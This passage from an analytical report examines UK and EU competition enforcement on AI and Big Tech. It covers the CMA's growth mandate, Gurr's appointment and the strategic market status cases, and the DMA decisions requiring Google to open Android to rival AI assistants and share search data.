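The steer covers only matters of discretion. Ministers could not use it to redefine control over a company, so it could not have changed the legal question in Microsoft/OpenAI even if it had come out in time. It can, however, affect whether officials open the next AI inquiry. That influence is harder for outsiders to check because an authority seldom publishes its reasons for not opening a case.

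The government has a good constitutional argument for giving such instructions. Somebody has to choose which problems a public agency tackles first, and voters can remove ministers but not the CMA's board. Gurr told the Business and Trade Committee that independent experts should decide individual cases within a framework set by elected politicians. The argument is awkward for Meagher, who complained that competition policy had escaped public scrutiny. Published instructions from an elected government restore some of that scrutiny, even if she would probably dislike what they say.

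Gurr's economic argument was that companies hold off on investments that take 10 to 30 years to pay back when they cannot tell what the rules will be. The Conservative MP Alison Griffiths objected that, under the same legal system, British financial technology attracts more inward investment than that of any country except China and the United States. Gurr attributed part of that success to open banking, a CMA initiative that opened banks' data to newcomers. The example supports his critics at least as much as it supports him, because the CMA had intervened heavily against large incumbents and investment followed.

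Both leaders deny that the growth mandate will harm consumers. City AM's *Growth mandate won’t harm consumers, says competition watchdog* reports that Cardell told MPs she saw "no tension" between growth and consumer protection. Gurr called his approach a constrained optimisation problem, in which the CMA should seek as much business investment as possible without reducing competition or harming consumers. Under that rule, the CMA could not approve a merger that plainly damaged competition just because it would bring a new data centre. But the effects of AI deals are seldom that clear. If officials put the chance of serious harm near the legal threshold, the rule does not settle the case, and an instruction to favour investment may well decide it.

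### The 4Ps and the plan to change who decides

Cardell had meanwhile introduced a programme called the "4Ps", for pace, predictability, proportionality and process. Under it, the CMA set faster targets for merger reviews and promised more contact with the companies involved. Gurr told MPs that businesses had complained about slow and unclear procedures. Faster reviews can be just as rigorous, and delay harms small firms as well as large ones.

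Ministers proposed deeper changes in January 2026, in the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* (2026). CMA staff carry out the first phase of a merger review. If they find a serious problem, the deal goes to a second phase, in which a group drawn from an independent panel decides. The board and its chair have no say in that decision. The department proposed to replace the group with a committee of the board, as in the digital markets regime. The committee would have a majority of non-executives and would decide in light of the board's priorities.

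Gurr considers the present system slow, baffling to foreign companies and poorly accountable, because nothing connects the government's steer to the panel that decides the largest cases. Critics value the panel for that separation. Under the new model, ministers still could not decide cases, but they appoint the chair, who leads the board, and the board's priorities would bind the decision-makers more closely. According to Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*, the CMA endorsed most of the plan in March 2026 but publicly defended part of its independence by opposing a suggestion that ministers should approve changes to its main guidance.

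### Gurr's confirmation and the Amazon question

The Business and Trade Committee, which examines the government's choice of CMA chair, questioned Gurr on 24 February 2026. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said ministers had "effectively removed" Gurr's predecessor. Asked whether he would step aside from any decision to give Amazon strategic market status, Gurr said he would take it case by case. Byrne told him the perception would be a problem.

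The committee found Gurr competent and independent enough for the job but, openDemocracy reports, criticised a process that had produced only one appointable candidate. The government confirmed him on 27 February for five years. According to Macfarlanes, the committee's non-binding requests to ministers included making clear that growth must not come through harmful concentration and considering requiring Gurr to stay out of the Amazon decision.

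Gurr withdrew from a case about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Yan (2026), in *Inside ex-Amazon Exec’s Appointment to UK Competition Watchdog*, quotes his letter to the committee announcing the withdrawal, in which he maintained that no actual conflict of interest could arise. He had also sold his Amazon shares when he became interim chair. The economist Tommaso Valletti told Yan that a recusal deals with "narrow conflicts, not broader influence", and that he worried more about Gurr's effect on the agency's priorities and willingness to intervene.

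Valletti's point is close to Meagher's own argument about ideas, but a career in business is weak evidence for it, since Meagher herself worked in corporate law before becoming a critic. Kip Meek's departure is stronger evidence. He led the CMA's cloud inquiry, which found in July 2025 that the agency should act on the dominance of Microsoft and Amazon. He left in January 2026, a year early, and confirmed that he did so because of fears about the CMA's independence and the lack of progress since his findings. He was well placed to judge, though slow progress could also have had other causes, including a budgeting error that forced the CMA to cut its staff by 10%.

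### Google, Apple and Microsoft

The CMA's use of its digital powers is a better test of capture than anyone's background. It can designate a firm as having strategic market status if the firm has substantial, entrenched market power and a strategically significant position in a digital activity. Designation lasts five years, implies no wrongdoing and imposes no duties by itself. The CMA must then write binding conduct requirements for the firm or accept voluntary commitments.

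| Firm and activity | Designation | Measures by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, search and search advertising | October 2025 | Binding rules on publishers' content, fair ranking and data portability; a rule on user choice proposed |
| Google and Apple, mobile platforms | In force | Voluntary commitments |
| Microsoft, business software | Proposed October 2026 | None yet; final decision due by 13 February 2027 |

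Google's AI features are already subject to one of these rules. *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* (Southern, 2026) reports that since June 2026 Google has had to let publishers opt out of AI features in search and attribute their content more clearly. A newspaper that gets many of its readers from Google can hardly leave the search results to stop an AI summary from replacing its articles, but the opt-out lets it refuse the summary and keep its listing. The CMA (2026) calls this a world first. The rule also comes close to what Meagher wants from enforcers, since it directly benefits suppliers who depend on a powerful buyer. Publishers have had less success with payment. MPs complained in February that the CMA had put off the publishers' demand for fair terms by at least a year.

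Later that June the CMA also required Google to rank ordinary search results objectively and to share data with other services, according to *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026). In September it proposed that Android and Chrome users choose a search service when they start and again every year. The options would include AI assistants such as ChatGPT if they meet technical and security criteria. DuckDuckGo, Microsoft, OpenAI and several publishers' associations were among the respondents, according to *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026). The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026.

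The CMA has been gentler with mobile platforms. It chose voluntary commitments from Google and Apple on issues such as the fair ranking of apps, which Byrne called "frankly legally meaningless". Gurr answered that the commitments take effect in months and that the CMA will impose binding rules if they fail. His approach is sensible only if the companies believe that threat, and the CMA's staffing does not make it more believable. Macfarlanes reports that the unit running the digital regime, which the CMA had planned to expand to 200 people, shrank by 16% to 62 in little more than a year.

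The Microsoft case could matter most for AI. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would designate the company's business software. The agency is examining product bundling and the position of rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to Ingham's *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026). The CMA may also do further work on interoperability, AI features and cloud licensing, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). These powers do not require the CMA to show that Microsoft controls another company, which was the obstacle in the OpenAI case. None of the three designations so far concerns Amazon's cloud business.

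The CMA's record shows that it does not do whatever Big Tech wants. It imposed binding rules on Google's AI features a year after the government's steer. It could have used its powers faster and more forcefully, but it has acted against three of the largest technology companies in turn.

### Mergers since 2025

Merger control has changed more. The CMA blocked one merger in 2024 and no new ones in 2025, the first year without a prohibition since 2017. In January 2026 it blocked Aramark's purchase of the catering company Entier. Gurr rightly warned MPs against reading much into such small numbers. If prohibitions occurred at random and averaged two a year, about one year in seven would have none.

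Macfarlanes found that the CMA had opened fewer first-phase merger cases in the financial year to March 2026 than in any other year under the current regime, and had sent close to a record low number to the second phase. Gurr said the workload depends on how many deals companies make, but it also depends partly on officials, because companies need not notify mergers in the UK and officials choose which of the others to call in. The steer's advice on parallel action abroad would also reduce the number of cases. The fall is therefore consistent with the government's openly stated policy, but it does not show whether the CMA let through any merger that it should have stopped.

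### Political direction or capture

Ministers direct a regulator lawfully when they do it in public, apply the same priorities to every company and leave individual cases alone. Signs of capture would be private contact about a named case, officials changing their conclusions after such contact, or softer treatment of companies with access to ministers than of comparable companies without it. The steer is lawful by this standard. Bokkerink's removal is less clear-cut, because the remaining officials could all see what had happened to a chair whom ministers thought insufficiently keen on growth. Gurr told MPs that he had seen "absolutely no interference of any kind" in individual decisions, and no published document contradicts him.

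Meagher's argument about ideas is harder to test, since ministers and officials who sincerely believe that lighter enforcement brings growth will behave much like people whom companies have persuaded. Gurr conceded part of her point, saying that businesses have organisations that come to the CMA and that it is sometimes harder to get the consumer's voice into the room. He has set up a consumer council alongside the business one, and the CMA received more than 50,000 responses when it investigated veterinary services, but few members of the public are likely to write in about exclusive computing contracts. A useful test would be whether the CMA measures the additional investment its lighter approach to mergers has brought in, and changes course if there is none.

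Foxglove's allegation that political pressure decided Microsoft/OpenAI relies heavily on timing. The CMA closed the case on 5 March 2025, six weeks after Bokkerink left and ten weeks after the ministers' letter. But in January 2025 Microsoft also gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which gave the CMA a legal reason to reach the same result. Senior officials, not the chair, decide first-phase merger cases. The CMA had also let Microsoft's deal with Mistral through before Labour came to power, and Google's with Anthropic while Bokkerink was still chair. The European Commission, which does not answer to British ministers, had already dropped its own review of Microsoft/OpenAI.

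Pressure may still have affected the decision, for example by making officials less willing to argue that Microsoft had already gained control in 2023. Showing this would require drafts and internal advice from before 21 January 2025 in which officials were heading towards a different conclusion.

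## Whether the EU's digital rules answer the charge of weak enforcement

The European Commission had rules like the UK's strategic market status regime before the CMA did. The EU passed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022, after years in which competition cases against large digital firms had come too late to help their rivals. Any answer the Commission has to the charge of weak enforcement on AI lies mostly in how it uses this law.

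### How the DMA works

The DMA applies to ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, operating systems, social networks, messaging, browsers, cloud computing and virtual assistants. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for one of these services if both the company and the service meet size thresholds. The company must have EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion a year or a market value of at least €75 billion. The service must have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper if it doesn't meet these thresholds.

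A gatekeeper then has six months to comply with a fixed set of duties. For example, it may not rank its own products above those of rivals or combine people's data across its services without their consent. Two of the duties matter most for AI. Article 6(7) requires the owner of an operating system to give other developers free access to the features its own services use. Article 6(11) requires a dominant search engine to share data about what people search for and click on.

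The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and up to 20% for a repeat offence. After three infringement decisions in eight years, it can temporarily ban the company from making acquisitions or order a break-up. Its first DMA fines, in April 2025, were far below those limits, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Apple's fine was about 0.14% of its turnover, based on sales of $391 billion in its 2024 financial year.

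### Why AI fits the list badly

Generative AI is not one of the ten services listed in the DMA. An AI assistant therefore comes under the law mainly when a gatekeeper builds it into a listed service, as Google has done with Gemini on Android phones. A stand-alone chatbot might count as a virtual assistant, which the law defines as software that handles requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls devices. ChatGPT fits that definition when it books a restaurant table, but less well when it drafts a letter. The Commission named no virtual assistants in its first round of designations in September 2023.

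The three-year test is another obstacle. OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the feature launched only in late 2024, so the presumption could not yet apply. The Commission can still designate a company whose position will foreseeably become entrenched, but may then impose only some of the duties.

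ICLE, the research centre that defended the AI partnerships, told the Commission that listing AI as a core platform service would be "inappropriate and counterproductive", because AI is a varied collection of technologies and uses. This is a good argument against a single entry for "artificial intelligence", but a weaker one against an entry for chatbots or foundation models, since the existing list already separates browsers from search engines by function.

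### The charge against the Commission

The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group with a European office, made the complaint most directly when the Commission consulted on its review of the DMA. The group wrote in *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act* that the Commission had taken "no action under the DMA" on AI or cloud computing despite mounting evidence of problems in both. It asked the Commission to designate the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the assistants and chatbots of companies such as Apple, Amazon and OpenAI, and to investigate adding foundation models to the list. The group conceded that parts of the DMA "fit uneasily" with cloud and AI, which would probably also need further rules and competition cases.

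SOMO, where Meagher is a fellow, has been more positive about the DMA. Silva's *Digital Markets Act*, which assesses the law's first year, calls it a pivotal moment in platform regulation and describes the EU as bold in the face of Big Tech's pushback.

In her ProMarket article of March 2025, Meagher commented that the DMA keeps break-ups as a last resort, but she did not apply the point to AI. Her theory implies, however, that the DMA would fall short even if the Commission enforced it energetically. Nearly all of its duties are what she calls extrinsic limits, and none caps how large a company may become. A gatekeeper can obey every rule and still grow, and it keeps the money and lawyers to contest the next rule. If this inference is right, the Commission could correct its inactivity within the DMA, but limiting size would need a different law.

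### The Google decisions of July 2026

On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened two "specification proceedings" to spell out how a gatekeeper must carry out a duty it already has. It published draft measures in April and issued binding decisions on 16 July (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

One decision requires Google to share the data it uses to improve its own search engine with rival search engines, after anonymising it and at a price set by a formula. AI chatbots that offer search are also eligible to receive the data. Sharing must start in January 2027. The order is close to Meagher's proposal on data sharing, although one likely recipient, OpenAI, is not a small competitor.

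The other decision requires Google to open Android to rival AI assistants. About 60% of EU users have an Android phone. To be useful, an assistant on a phone has to be easy to summon, see what the user is doing, act inside other apps and run quickly. In Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), Alba Ribera Martínez, who follows the DMA closely, compares the April draft with the final text and finds that twelve of the thirteen original features survived, though the European Commission's page *Alphabet specification proceedings* refers to eleven features in the case. Google may now require rivals to get certified before using five of the features.

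| What the assistant needs | Example | Certification under the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| To be summoned | A button press or spoken wake word | No |
| To know the context | Data stored in other apps; what the user is doing | Yes, for these two features; no for live microphone, camera and screen data |
| To act | Booking a taxi in another app; changing a phone setting | Yes |
| To run on the phone | Using on-device models; working in the background | No |

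Suppose a user asks a rival assistant to book a taxi to the address in an earlier message. The assistant can activate and hear the request without a certificate, but it needs one from Google, or from a body that Google approves, to search stored messages and operate the taxi app. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users.

Ribera Martínez points out that in a 2025 decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from Article 6(7). She thinks the most likely reason for the change is that officials see software that acts on a user's behalf as riskier than the headphones and watches in the Apple case. That is a fair concern, since a malicious assistant with control of the screen could empty a bank account. But an independent body could check for the same dangers, so the concern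 does not explain why Google, whose Gemini competes with every applicant, should run the certification.

The final decision also gives Google more time and requires less public reporting. She says most of the deadlines moved from early 2027 to August 2027, and the one for wake words to August 2028. The Commission expects users to start benefiting in July 2027. The draft would have made Google supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final decision routinely requires this only for the final report on each feature, so rivals will find it harder to spot delays.

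Google appealed against both decisions in late September. Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* that the company would have to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymisation" and weaken Android's security. Google also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the search-data order until it rules, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The privacy objection has a precedent in AOL's 2006 release of search logs, which replaced names with numbers but still let reporters identify one user from her queries. The Commission's order includes several layers of anonymisation and lets Google assess the risks each recipient poses before sharing data.

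Six months from opening to decision is fast by the standards of competition law. The record looks worse when measured from 7 March 2024, when Google first had to comply with both articles. The Commission describes Google's data sharing so far as ineffective, and Android users will have waited more than three years for a right that was supposed to apply automatically.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

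The Open Markets Institute's complaint about cloud computing became outdated on 18 November 2025, when the Commission opened market investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure. On 25 June 2026, it reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers. They are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU but did not meet the numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The article's headline overstates the finding, which was still provisional.

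AI was part of the Commission's reasoning for its preliminary finding that AWS and Azure should be designated gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. A Chinese report, TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, summarises the Commission's view that customers face high switching costs and that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider. Much of the growth in demand for AI therefore stays with Amazon and Microsoft. This comes closer than anything in the merger reviews to the concern that Big Tech's power over AI rests on computing capacity.

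Stan (2026) reports in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the Commission planned to make the designations final that month. It had not done so by early December, although Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, cites a Reuters report that it will. The companies would then have six months to comply, so any duties would start in the middle of 2027. Those duties may not suit cloud computing, because EU legislators wrote most of them with consumer platforms in mind. The Commission is separately investigating whether they work for cloud services.

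These cases also bear on a question Meagher left open: whether to use a clear rule about size or a test of power that requires judgement. The DMA's thresholds are clear, but they did not capture the two largest cloud companies in Europe, probably because counting tens of millions of end users suits a social network better than a service sold to businesses. To reach those companies, the Commission had to return to investigating their power, which involves delay and discretion.

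### Abuse cases against Meta and Google

The DMA imposes no clear duty for some conduct, and there the Commission has fallen back on the ban on abuse of dominance. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would exclude general-purpose AI chatbots from WhatsApp's business service, which would leave its own assistant without rivals there. The DMA requires Meta to open WhatsApp to other messaging services but not to chatbots. The Commission opened a case on 4 December 2025 and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to order access for rivals while the investigation continued. It seldom uses such interim orders, and one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 was the first in almost two decades. Italy's competition authority moved faster, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms.

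Also in December 2025, the Commission began investigating whether Google abuses its dominance by using publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI without fair payment, and by letting publishers refuse only if they give up their place in search. The CMA's opt-out for publishers was in force within six months of that date, so the British regulator acted sooner than the Commission on this problem.

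### The review of the DMA

The Commission sent its review of the DMA to the Council in late April 2026, together with its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). Adding foundation models to the DMA's list of core platform services would require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the law, which usually takes years. The Commission can designate a cloud service or a virtual assistant without an amendment because both are already on the list. Its Google decisions of July relied on the existing entries for search engines and operating systems.

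### Early action and its critics

*How is the Digital Markets Act supporting AI innovation in Europe?* (2026), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, gives the best argument that the Commission is now doing enough in the right place. Most people carry one phone, so whoever controls its operating system can decide which assistants reach them. Assistants also improve with use. Bruegel argues that the market could therefore tip towards Google quickly and be hard to reverse, and that acting now is better than spending a decade dismantling a monopoly later. It adds that guaranteed access to phones would make Europe a better place to found and fund AI companies.

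The Android case supports the point about timing. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that on 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice confirmed a €4.125 billion fine on Google over older Android practices. The Commission had opened the case in 2015 and ordered Google to change its conduct in 2018, but by then Google's search engine was the default on most of the world's phones.

It is less certain that assistants will follow the same course. ChatGPT won its users as an ordinary app and website, without privileged access to Android, and the highest-ranked models in late 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Defaults matter more once assistants book taxis and answer messages, so the danger is real, but the market has not yet tipped towards Google. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a 2026 Bruegel working paper, called the Commission's April draft measures "substantive and well-targeted",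 but that was before Google gained its role in certification. Bruegel also sees a gap on Apple's phones, where a partnership between Apple and Google over Gemini could close the other main route to users. It thinks that deal deserves a separate investigation.

Other critics believe the EU is already too hostile to large companies. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House raised the possibility of tariffs in response to foreign rules that burden American technology companies, and in the accompanying fact sheet it said the DMA would face scrutiny. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, blaming the DMA's interoperability duties, and released them there about six months after their American launch. The delay did hurt those customers, but Apple chose to wait, and six months is short compared with the years a closed operating system can keep a rival out. The critics'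 argument would be stronger if companies began to withhold AI products from Europe permanently.

### What the 2026 actions change

The Open Markets Institute's claim that the Commission had done nothing about AI under the DMA was accurate at the time but is now wrong. The Google decisions are binding and deal with the means by which a powerful company could exclude rival assistants. That is the right target under Meagher's definition of monopoly power, and the Commission did not have to show that anyone had paid a higher price. The claim that enforcement is slow is still more accurate. By early December 2026, no rival had received search data or equal access to Android under these decisions, and neither cloud company had any new duties.

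The decisions do not address Meagher's objection to the size of these companies. If they work, Google will face stronger competition from other assistants, but companies of similar size make or finance several of those, and Amazon and Microsoft will still own the computers many of them run on. The DMA does not cover Nvidia's chips, because they are not a core platform service. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about every acquisition they plan in the digital sector, but the DMA lets the Commission block one only after the company has repeatedly broken the rules.
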